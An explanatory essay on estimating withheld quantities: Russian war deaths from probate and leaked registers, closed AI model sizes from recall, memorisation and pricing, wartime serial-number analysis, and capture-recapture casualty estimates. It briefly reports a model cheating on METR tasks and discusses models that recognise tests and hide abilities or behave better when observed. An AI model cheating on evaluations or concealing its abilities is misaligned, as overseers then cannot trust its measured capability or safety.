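Mediazona's journalists, the BBC and a team of volunteers start with a list of names, which they collect from relatives' social media posts, local news and statements by regional officials, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). UA.News' *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen* describes how they also use photographs of the memorial desks that schools install for former pupils. They try to confirm that each man existed, died and took part in the war. The list had 286,000 names by 6 November 2026, which is a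 lower bound on the number of deaths because many families never announce one.

For the rest they use the Probate Registry, a public database of inheritance cases. When far more cases than usual concern young men, the war is the likely cause. But many soldiers die without leaving anything to inherit, so the team has to convert cases into deaths. It looks up the men on its list and finds what share of them appear in the registry:

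deaths = excess probate cases ÷ share of the named dead who have a probate case

In an invented example, a list of known war dead contains 2,000 men in their early thirties, and 1,000 of them have a probate case. If the probate registry has 6,000 more cases than expected for that age group, and these also represent half of the deaths, about 12,000 men in the group have died in the war. The method is a form of capture-recapture.

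The calculation assumes that unnamed men are as likely to have a probate case as named ones, but families who post an obituary may also be more likely to claim an inheritance. If only 40% of the unnamed men had a case, their 5,000 cases would represent 12,500 deaths, and the total would be 14,500 instead of 12,000. The team therefore calculates the share with a case separately for different ages and social groups. For groups that seldom appear in the registry, such as prisoners, it assumes more deaths per case, according to Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026). Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026) reports that the team calibrated the ratio on career officers, the most stable group on the list, and then adjusted it as conscripts, mercenaries and volunteers joined the army.

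The first estimate, which Kobak helped produce, was about 47,000 deaths by May 2023. Meduza's *Bring out your dead* (2023) gave a range of 40,000 to 55,000 for men under 50. The estimate passed 160,000 in February 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025), and reached 219,000 that August. The latest estimate from probate records, published in May 2026, was 352,000 deaths by the end of 2025.

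Part of the last increase came from men whom earlier estimates had left out. In July 2024 Russian military units began asking courts in large numbers to declare missing soldiers dead. Courts had previously received about 8,100 petitions a year to declare people missing or dead. They received 22,900 in 2024 and 79,800 in 2025, 86,500 more than normal over the two years. Meanwhile, the Probate Registry had accumulated about 52,000 excess cases in which the death was registered at least six months after it occurred. Applying the usual ratio to these cases gave about 90,000 deaths.

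The team adopted 90,000 partly because the two results differ by only 3,500. But both are probably too high. A military unit may file two petitions for the same man, and removing every petition that could be a duplicate leaves about 61,800. The ratio comes from men whose deaths became public. Few men whom a court declared dead after months without news appear on the list, so the team could not check whether the ratio applies to them. Meduza says the data most directly support a figure between 52,000 and 61,900.

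### The leaked death register

In November 2026 the hacking groups Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow announced that they had broken into Rosstat and passed its death records to journalists. After removing duplicates, Mediazona and Meduza were left with records of 11,658,178 deaths from January 2021 to 29 September 2026. The records had no names but gave each person's age, place of death and usually the cause.

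Fakti.bg's *Russia's secrets laid bare*, which summarises the BBC's analysis, gives 490,334 military deaths: 425,174 with military action as the cause of death, 14,093 identified from employment data, and 51,067 people declared dead by courts. Rosstat denied that any protected information had leaked, but the records are probably genuine. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports that they matched the list of names, the Probate Registry, court rulings and statistics Rosstat had already published. A forger would have struggled to make millions of invented records fit all of these.

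Russian doctors had often recorded the wrong cause of death during the pandemic, apparently under pressure, so the journalists also calculated excess deaths among men, which do not depend on the recorded cause, and got consistent results. The war's effect on young men is too large for the choice of baseline to matter much. In 2025 the war accounted for 65% of all deaths among men aged 18 to 24, nearly tripling deaths in that group. By comparison, COVID-19 raised Russia's total deaths by about a fifth in 2020.

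For the earlier years of the war, the leak supports the probate method. 24 Chasa's *700 000 загинали руснаци във войната*, a Bulgarian version of Meduza's study, reports that the probate estimates closely matched the death register once enough time had passed. This is good evidence for the ratio, though Meduza and Mediazona were checking their own work. The comparison is little help in finding deaths they missed, because families cannot normally open an inheritance case until someone has registered the death, so a soldier whose death nobody has registered is missing from both databases.

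The leak is also relevant to the 90,000 late deaths. Courts had declared only about 51,000 men dead by September 2026, well below the 86,500 extra petitions they had received by the end of 2025. That favours the lower estimate. But the categories don't match exactly, because the 90,000 also included men whose bodies were returned or identified late. Mediazona also thinks its earlier estimates of missing soldiers were, if anything, too low.

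The journalists estimated the deaths not yet registered with a method borrowed from insurers, who have to set aside money for accidents that customers have not yet reported. The journalists study how long earlier deaths took to register and assume that recent ones will take about as long. If registrars usually record 40% of deaths within six months, and the register shows 8,000 deaths for a month that ended six months ago, the true number for that month is about 20,000. If registration has slowed and only 32% have been recorded, the true number is 25,000.

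Other outlets analysed the same leak. The table gives their results as reported in Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026).

| Outlet | Deaths already registered | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Meduza and Mediazona | 490,000 | more than 720,000 |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | 490,000 | 670,000 |
| iStories | 474,000–499,000 | 611,000 |
| Proekt | 474,000 | – |

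The outlets' counts of registered deaths differ by about 5%, mainly because they included different causes of death. They worked separately but from the same database, so their agreement shows only that they cleaned and classified the data in similar ways. The totals differ by almost a fifth. iStories left out everyone a court had declared dead. Meduza thinks Novaya Gazeta Europe failed to allow for legal changes that altered how quickly registrars recorded deaths.

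Mediazona has a database of about 160,000 men whose families have reported them missing since 2023, and its reporting suggests that only about 10% survived, according to Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion*. That would mean about 144,000 deaths, some of which registrars have since recorded. But the highest estimate requires about 230,000 unregistered deaths. The rest of those would have to be men whose families posted no notice, or whose bodies the army had recovered but whose deaths were not yet registered. There may well be many of both, but this part of the estimate depends on the model. Nearly all the uncertainty concerns the most recent twelve months, so the total should become clearer as registrars catch up.

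### What Russia stopped publishing

Russia has made each of these methods harder to use. Around 2024 Rosstat stopped publishing deaths from external causes, the category that includes war wounds, and in mid-2025 it stopped publishing all mortality data. Without the leak, outsiders could not have calculated excess deaths from official statistics for the latest part of the war.

In the last days of 2025, all cases about declaring people missing or dead also disappeared from court websites in 50 regions, according to Mediazona's *How many Russian soldiers died in the war with Ukraine* (2026). The courts removed civilian cases along with those filed by military units. This removed the main public check on how many soldiers had died without a body being found, just as that group was growing fastest.

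Collecting names has become more dangerous too. A court in Yaroslavl sentenced a man to 14 years for treason after he allegedly passed a video of military graves to Ukrainian intelligence, and Mediazona now asks volunteers not to send it videos from cemeteries. If fewer names reach the list, it becomes a weaker lower bound on deaths. The probate estimate is less affected, because it needs only enough names to calculate what share of the dead have an inheritance case. It would become biased if the names still being collected were increasingly unrepresentative of the soldiers who died.

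## Model behaviour and published scores as evidence of size and capability

Anyone can question a released AI model, and analysts use its answers to estimate what its developer withholds: the model's size (its number of parameters), the computation used to train it, what it can do, and what the developer's unreleased models can do. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others. A well-trained small model can outperform a larger one, and a company may have a better model than any it sells.

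### Estimating size from rare facts

A language model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but it cannot deduce the year a provincial museum opened and must have stored it during training. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about nine bits, and experiments suggest that models store between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A larger model therefore has room for more facts. Even small models store the famous ones, so the extra facts in a larger model are mostly obscure.

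Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to estimate the size of closed models. Li is chief scientist of Pine AI, an AI assistant company, and the sole author of the paper, which is a preprint. His method has five steps:

1. Collect 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The hard ones come mainly from databases of places, institutions and computer scientists, because a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know.
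2. Sort them into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.
3. Score each model by its share of correct answers, averaged across the tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero.
4. Fit a line relating score to the logarithm of size, using 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.
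5. Read the size of a closed model off the line.

The line fits well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R-squared = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. But using the line to estimate size from a score magnifies small errors. One extra point raises the estimated size by about 16%, and ten extra points more than quadruple it.

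To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the omitted model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The method did worst on a version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further, estimating its size at about 490 billion parameters when it has 70 billion. Li used these errors to calculate a 90% prediction interval, which extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate.

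GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which implies an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that range is probably too narrow, because Li had only two calibration points above a trillion parameters and had to extend the line to about three times the size of the largest model on it.

Li also describes factual recall as a lower bound on size. The strict bound is too low to be useful, because 1,400 facts at nine bits each would fit into about 6,000 parameters. The estimates of trillions of parameters come from the fitted line, which works for closed models only if they recall about as many facts as open models of the same size.

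Refusals lower the size estimates. Li's questions about computer scientists invited the model to say when it did not know the answer, and some models do this much more often than others. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's line would make it less than a twentieth of the size of 3.7 Sonnet. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus were 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, and Li attributes the fall to more cautious answering rather than a reduction in size.

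Guessing raises a model's score, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 knows more than its rivals but admits ignorance less often. Some of its lead in Li's ranking may therefore come from a greater willingness to guess.

### How the estimate for GPT-5.5 changed

Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on Twitter. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran his code and found two serious problems. Li's scoring subtracted marks for wrong answers, but his code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which often guess. Without the adjustment, small models scored worse, the fitted line of score against size became steeper,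 and a high score corresponded to a smaller model than before.

The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom shared a name with another researcher. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented this figure as evidence of how much the estimate depended on the method, not as the model's true size.

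Li agreed, replying that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on how the answers were scored and which calibration models were chosen. The current paper, with its figure of 4.7 trillion, is his revision, which drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and reports intervals.

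A good fit to the open models does not show which settings are right. Li chose his original settings because they fitted well. Sturgeon and Chan found a milder penalty that fitted even better, but it gave sizes for closed models that "seemed quite low" to them. Nobody outside the companies knows the true sizes, so an analyst may end up with the settings whose estimates match what people already believe.

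The critics did confirm Li's finding that open models of a given size recalled about as many obscure facts in 2026 as in 2023, so the line does not go out of date quickly. Scores on reasoning tests go out of date faster. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models of the same size improved by about two points a month, which makes the test a poor guide to size.

### Estimating size from memorised books

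In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measures a model's memory without factual questions or a judge. Almost every developer trains on *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and a larger model remembers more of the wording. Nikolić took short fragments from 37 such texts, asked each model for the next word and recorded how often it was right. The test used 123,000 prompts per model, covering several fragment lengths, five wordings of the request and four obscure texts for comparison.

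Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then reduced each model's hundreds of accuracy figures to the one number on which the models differed most. Nikolić related this number to size in 19 open *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every word. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves his estimates for other models and treats the result as a lower bound.

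Many large models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which, unlike dense models, use only some of their parameters for each word. They may therefore remember less than their total size would suggest. Nikolić tried the method on 16 such open models, along with a second test that finds the largest dense model the target clearly outperforms. The resulting bounds never exceeded the true size, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. This is encouraging, but a method that fails for one model in ten could easily succeed on all 16 by chance.

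The table compares the two methods' size estimates for four closed models, in billions of parameters. Li's figures for the Claude models are from versions that reason before answering, which Nikolić excluded.

| Model | Li, best estimate | Li, 90% interval | Nikolić, before halving | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 | 163 | 111 |
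| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 | 240–2,500 | 563 | 405 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 | 866 | 433 |

Nikolić's lower bounds are all compatible with Li's intervals, and the bound for Sonnet 4.6 rules out the lowest sizes in Li's interval. But the two methods order the models differently by size. On Li's figures, GPT-4.1 is nearly three times the size of Sonnet 4.6, while on Nikolić's unhalved figures it is less than a quarter of the size. Both could be nearly right if GPT-4.1 has many parameters but uses few of them at a time. OpenAI may also have trained its models not to recite books, which would lower Nikolić's figures but not Li's.

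Nikolić notes that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same lower bound, 111 billion parameters, and suggests that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. The matching bounds are weak evidence for this, because both models could be far above the minimum, and by different amounts.

### Estimating size from price and speed

The older approach starts from the cost of running a model. To produce each word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of one), a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory. For a single user, this limits the speed:

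tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ (parameters in use × bytes per parameter)

In an invented example, a group of chips can read 24 trillion bytes a second. A model that uses 400 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, can produce at most 60 tokens a second on those chips. A model that uses 800 billion parameters has the same limit if the company has compressed each one into half a byte. An analyst who knows only that the model produces 60 tokens a second cannot tell which of the two it is.

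Price is weak evidence of a model's size, since a company that wants to make money has to charge more for a model that costs more to run. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used price and speed to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, on the assumption that Anthropic charged a large markup. Epoch AI called its figures for closed models "rather uncertain". Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains that speed and price also affect each other, because a company can serve the same model faster at a higher cost per token.

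Competition makes prices harder to interpret. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, and that each price is 80% of the previous model's. One company was probably matching the other's prices, since it is very unlikely that both built models of the same size and then shrank them by the same fraction.

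Old prices are also a poor guide to new models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Smaller models, cheaper computing and lower margins could all have contributed, and an analyst has to know how much each did to estimate size from price.

A more technical method uses response times and the probabilities that some companies report for each token. A model calculates its score for every possible next token from a much shorter list of internal numbers. An outsider who collects enough probabilities can work out the length of that list from patterns in them, then use the delay before the first token to roughly estimate the number of layers and parameters. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 32 open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties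 with Restrictive API Access*. Their estimates of total size were off by about 53% on average for models above three billion parameters.

That looks better than Li's result, but Ellis and colleagues tested no closed models, and they needed more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost at least $1.6 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price. A company can also block the method. Earlier versions relied on extra controls over token probabilities, which most large providers have since removed or restricted.

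### Whether the methods make the same mistakes

Factual recall and memorised text are not fully independent ways to estimate a model's size. Both measure what a model remembers, and both compare closed models with open ones, including several of the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They can therefore share errors that agreement between them would not reveal. If OpenAI and Anthropic train for longer or on better data than the developers of open models, their models may remember more per parameter, and both methods will overestimate the models' size. If the companies train their models to be cautious about what they repeat, both methods may underestimate their size.

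Price and speed depend on hardware, compression and profit margins, which have little to do with how many facts a model remembers. This makes estimates based on price and speed a more useful check on those based on factual recall. However, price and speed mainly reflect the parameters used for each token, while factual recall tracks the total. Among open mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, while the number of parameters used for each token explained only 41%. The two methods could therefore give very different estimates for the same model without either being wrong.

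Even a perfect figure for size would not give the training computation, which analysts usually approximate as:

computation = 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

Training a dense model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total size that uses 50 billion parameters per token takes a twentieth of that, and doubling the training data doubles either figure. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of training tokens or the number of parameters used per token.

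Test scores cannot replace withheld figures for computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared computation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance. But among models from the same company and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much computation as those at the 90th to get the same result. Estimates of computation based on scores are therefore uncertain by about that factor.

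### What a released model can do

Testers can measure a released model's abilities directly, but the results can vary widely with test conditions. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

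Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have completed the task without cheating, but counting it as a success gives credit for something other than the task. The lowest figure is the safest lower bound. METR also considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures show little more than that the time horizon is long.

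A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard-software score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher score is better evidence of what someone could do with GPT-6 Astra.

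Li's simpler test, a set of factual questions, has the same problem. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 11. Reasoning adds no parameters, but on Li's line relating score to size, a 17.3-point gain corresponds to a model 12 times larger.

Test results are usually lower bounds on a model's ability, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a better prompt, more attempts or better tools. Cheating or having seen the answers in training would make the score too high, so testers can be sure of the lower bound only if they rule out both.

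A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide an ability. Its score is then still a lower bound, but may be far below its actual ability, and repeating the test will not help if the model recognises it every time. Tests of conduct can err in either direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will cause harm less often in the laboratory than in use, so the measured rate of harm would be a minimum. An artificial scenario can also provoke behaviour that would rarely occur in practice, making the measured rate too high. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model have few ways to find out which is happening.

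### What an unreleased model can do

A company can use any model it sells, so its best public model gives a lower bound on the capability of its internal models. Its staff may also have a version without the public model's safeguards. To estimate internal capability more closely, outsiders need evidence of models they cannot use.

Companies sometimes publish work by unreleased models. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by such a model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can verify those proofs without trusting OpenAI, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

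Each correct manuscript shows that the model, with whatever help it had, could produce that result, but the collection does not show how often the model succeeds. If OpenAI chose the 722 from 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 72%, and if it chose them from 100,000, it was under 1%. Outsiders would also need to know how much computing each attempt used and what the mathematicians at OpenAI contributed. Skill at proofs is weak evidence about other abilities, such as breaking into computers.

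The lag between training and release is a rougher guide to the capability of a company's internal models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. If time horizons double every four months, a company that always waits seven months would have an internal model with about 3.4 times the time horizon of its public one. For a company that always waits two months, the ratio would be about 1.4. Outsiders usually learn the lag only after the release, if at all, and the average lag leaves out models that a company shelved or kept for itself.

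Analysts can instead forecast a model's score from the computation used to train it. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, ten times as much computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. If a company's public model scores 80% and it trains a typical successor with ten times the computation, the successor should score about 90%. The score would fall between about 82% and 94% in four cases out of five, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency. The spread was 186-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, so forecasts of mathematical ability would be even less certain.

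Even a firm limit on the successor's computation would not limit its abilities to a known level. Improvements shared across the industry cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, and a company might make a larger advance without telling anyone. A trend based on public models would not reflect such an advance until the company released something that used it. Until then, the best evidence may be staff accounts like those Mills collected.

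## Serial numbers and overlapping lists

Li could estimate the size of a closed AI model only by comparing it with models of known size. Two older techniques estimate a total without such a comparison. One uses the serial numbers on manufactured goods, and the other uses the overlap between incomplete lists.

### The highest number seen

Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on. An analyst has seen five of them, and the highest number was 60. The factory must have made at least 60 products, and it has probably made more, because the analyst is unlikely to have seen the last one.

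She has seen five of the numbers from 1 to 60 and missed 55. The missed numbers fall into five gaps, one below each number she has seen, so the average gap is 11. The gap above the highest number should be about as long as the others, which gives a total of 60 + 11, or 71. If she has seen k items and the highest number is m, the average gap is (m − k) ÷ k, so:

total = m + m/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) calls this the best linear unbiased estimator, meaning it is right on average and varies less than other linear formulas that are also right on average.

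An estimate from five items is still very uncertain. If the factory had made 107 products, there would be about a 5% chance that all five had numbers of 60 or below, so the total could reasonably be anything from 60 to a little over 100. With 20 items and the same highest number, the estimate would be 62 and the upper limit about 68.

### German tyres and tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any estimate of any factory's output.

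The Germans needed serial numbers to trace faulty parts and order the right spares, so the numbers were hard to drop. After 1940 they did replace the names of tank makers with three-letter codes, but at Magdeburg, Krupp reused its old plates, filing off its name and stamping on the code.

The analysts started with tyres, then moved on to tanks. The table compares their estimates of monthly tank production with the combined view of American and British intelligence in August 1942, and with the records of the German armaments ministry, which became available after the war.

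| Date | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for 1940 but within 10% for the other two dates. The conventional estimates were four and a half to eight times the actual figures. Ruggles and Brodie blame this overestimation on the impression of German invincibility left by the quick victories in Poland and France.

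The results for tyres were similar. From serial numbers, the analysts estimated that Germany made 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. Actual production that year averaged 186,100 a month. Other methods had given estimates of between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month.

### Skipped numbers and biased samples

The simple formula assumes that the maker uses every number. German tank makers did not, because they never put two models of the same tank in the same block of a hundred. If one model ended at 340, the next would start no lower than 400.

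The analysts measured these gaps using the last two digits of the serial numbers. If the makers had used every number, about 25% of the sampled tanks should have come from each quarter of the blocks. For the Mark I tank, 37% came from the lowest quarter and 18% from the highest. If the makers used every number in the lowest quarter, they used only about 68% of the numbers overall (100 ÷ (4 × 37)).

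Gearboxes were among the easier parts to work with. Their serial numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so the markings on a single new tank could update an estimate.

The moulds used to make tyres also had simple numbers starting from 1. Just before the Allied landings in Normandy, army intelligence wanted to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making, and the analysts had only two to examine. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres. About 20 of the newer tank's tyres came from one maker, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds, which matches the analysts' estimate.

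British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276. The estimate came this close partly by luck, since it assumed the moulds were working at full capacity.

The formula also assumes that every item is equally likely to be sampled. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the first tyre sample but only 15% of production, because many of the sampled tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts therefore treated aircraft tyres separately from other tyres.

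The analysts did worse with assault guns, which the collectors in the field had neglected. They had no examples of many types, and they underestimated production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943. Serial numbers on the guns themselves had indicated the right level of production, but the analysts did not adopt those figures.

Because of a similar gap, the first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, when Germany had made 1,900. Many of the early rockets were experimental and had their own series of numbers, and Germany never fired them at England or Belgium. Later estimates were off by at most 17%.

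Even an accurate count of parts can give the wrong number of finished weapons. In June and July 1944, the estimate from component numbers was that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs. Germany had probably made no more than 6,000, because it was short of sheet metal for final assembly. Counting a missile for every Chinese silo is the same conversion error.

### Two incomplete lists

People killed in a war have no serial numbers, but several organisations may each have listed some of them. Suppose one list has 200 victims, another has 150, and 50 people are on both. The first list includes a third of the people on the second. If it also includes a third of all victims, there were 600. This is two-list capture-recapture:

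total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600

Together, the two lists contain 300 different people, so the other 300 are on neither. In effect, the second list provides the trace rate of the first. Mediazona and Meduza used a version of this method to estimate Russian war deaths, and researchers could also try it on public lists of AI incidents.

Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012), in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, set out what the calculation assumes:

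- Both lists cover the same population.
- Everyone in it has the same chance of being on a given list.
- Being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.
- The researchers correctly identify who is on both.

They think that war deaths are unlikely to meet the conditions of equal chances and independence, even approximately.

Suppose there really were 600 victims, but the two organisations shared information, so that people on the first list were twice as likely as others to be on the second. The overlap would rise from 50 to 75, and the estimate would fall to 200 × 150 ÷ 75, or 400. Now suppose people on the first list were half as likely as others to be on the second, perhaps because families who trusted one organisation avoided the other. The overlap would fall to 30, and the estimate would rise to 1,000.

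The estimate can be too low even if the organisations never share information. Suppose 300 victims lived in towns, where each list recorded half of them, and 300 lived in remote villages, where each recorded a tenth. Each list would have 180 names, and 78 people would be on both, giving an estimate of only about 415. Researchers who knew where the victims had lived could avoid this by making separate estimates for the towns and villages, which gives 300 for each. But they can do this only for differences that the lists record.

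Matching mistakes usually push the estimate up instead. If the researchers in the original example missed ten of the 50 matches because of different spellings, they would get 750 rather than 600.

### Three or more lists

With only two lists, researchers have to assume that the lists are independent, because they know nothing about the people who are on neither. A third list includes some of those people, so researchers can use it to check the assumption.

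In another invented example, the third list has 70 victims. Of these, 20 are also on both other lists, 20 are on the first only, ten are on the second only, and 20 are on neither. If the first two lists were independent, about ten victims (20 × 10 ÷ 20) would be on neither. The actual number is twice that, so the first two lists tend to include the same people.

Among people not on the third list, 30 are on both of the first two lists, 60 are on only the first and 45 are on only the second. If the first two lists are independent, 60 × 45 ÷ 30, or 90 people, are on no list. If the first two lists depend on each other as much as they do among people on the third list, the number is 180.

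Each added list roughly doubles the number of list combinations that researchers can observe, from three with two lists to seven with three and 15 with four. This lets them fit models with several kinds of dependence between lists and reject those that do not match the data.

However, researchers can test a model only on people who are on at least one list. They have to assume that it also describes people on none, and no data can test this assumption. If soldiers killed everyone in a village and left no witnesses, the victims may have had no chance of being on any list, and the overlaps would not reveal them. Similarly, surveys at the North Korean border missed households in which everyone had died.

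### Kosovo

*Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002), a report for the international war crimes tribunal, estimated how many Kosovo Albanians were killed in those months. It used four lists of the dead. Three came from interviews with survivors by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the OSCE, a European security organisation, and the fourth came from exhumations by international teams.

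The lists contained roughly 10,000 reports of named victims, which the researchers reduced to 4,400 people by removing duplicates. Only 27 people were on all four lists and 3,218 were on just one, which suggested that many more victims were on none.

The researchers first estimated the total from pairs of lists. Human Rights Watch listed 685 victims and the OSCE listed 1,786, with 224 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 5,461. The highest estimate from any pair was 9,689. Four of the six pairs gave estimates below 7,155, the researchers' minimum count of documented deaths, including unnamed victims. The lists were therefore not independent and tended to include the same people.

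Estimates using three lists at a time ranged from 8,014 to 22,331 deaths. Using all four lists allowed 113 possible models, nine of which fitted acceptably. The final estimate was 10,356 deaths, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122.

The Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade and its partner in Kosovo later compiled the Kosovo Memory Book, a register of 13,517 people that was meant to name everyone who died in the conflict between 1998 and 2000. Krüger and Ball (2014), in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, compared it with ten other databases and concluded that it was probably missing no more than a few tens of deaths. Ball had also led the work on the 2002 estimate, but Spagat (2014) evaluated the register separately in *A Triumph of Remembering* and reached much the same conclusion.

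For the period of the estimate, Spagat counted 9,790 violent deaths in the register, so the estimate was only about 6% too high. Some of the excess may come from false reports, since a false name on one list adds more than one death to the estimated total. In the example with 600 victims, adding 15 invented names to the second list would raise the estimated total to 660. The register's researchers found that 1,308 people whom other sources had reported as dead or missing were alive.

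The regional estimates were less accurate. They were 25% too high in the north, 37% too high in the south and 22% too high in the east, but 13% too low in the west. As with LACIE's wheat forecasts, some of the errors cancelled out in the total.

The estimate and the register also cover different people. Ball and colleagues described their figure as the number of Albanian civilians killed, while the register includes some military personnel, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Multiple Systems Estimation*. Soldiers and police make up 24% of the register for 1998–2000. If their share was the same in the spring of 1999, about 7,500 civilians died, and the estimate was nearly 40% too high. But the four lists probably included some fighters too, especially among the exhumed bodies, so the real error is probably between 6% and 40%.

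The estimate was right that the list of 4,400 names was far from complete, which critics had doubted at the time.

### Peru

Between 1980 and 2000 the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, fought the Peruvian state. In 2003 Peru's truth commission used capture-recapture to estimate about 69,000 deaths from about 25,000 documented ones. The state had killed more of the documented victims, but the commission estimated that the Shining Path had killed more people overall. Peru has no near-complete register of deaths that could settle the dispute over these estimates.

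Few of the Shining Path's victims were on any list except the commission's own, and only nine of 59 regions had enough overlap between lists to estimate these deaths directly. The commission therefore estimated all deaths and subtracted its estimate of those caused by the state. Like any residual, the result contained the errors of both estimates.

Rendón (2019) objected to this method. He made direct estimates for the nine regions and extended them to the rest of the country, which gave a total of 48,000 killings. He concluded that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. He later added that the commission's method could produce negative numbers of killings.

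Two of the commission's original analysts replied that choosing regions with a lot of overlap biases the result, because more overlap means a smaller estimate. They also matched the commission's records with a separate government survey, which raised the number of known Shining Path victims to 17,687. They calculated that Rendón's method gave only 15,089. Rendón answered that his estimate was 18,341, much closer to the new count than the commission's 31,331.

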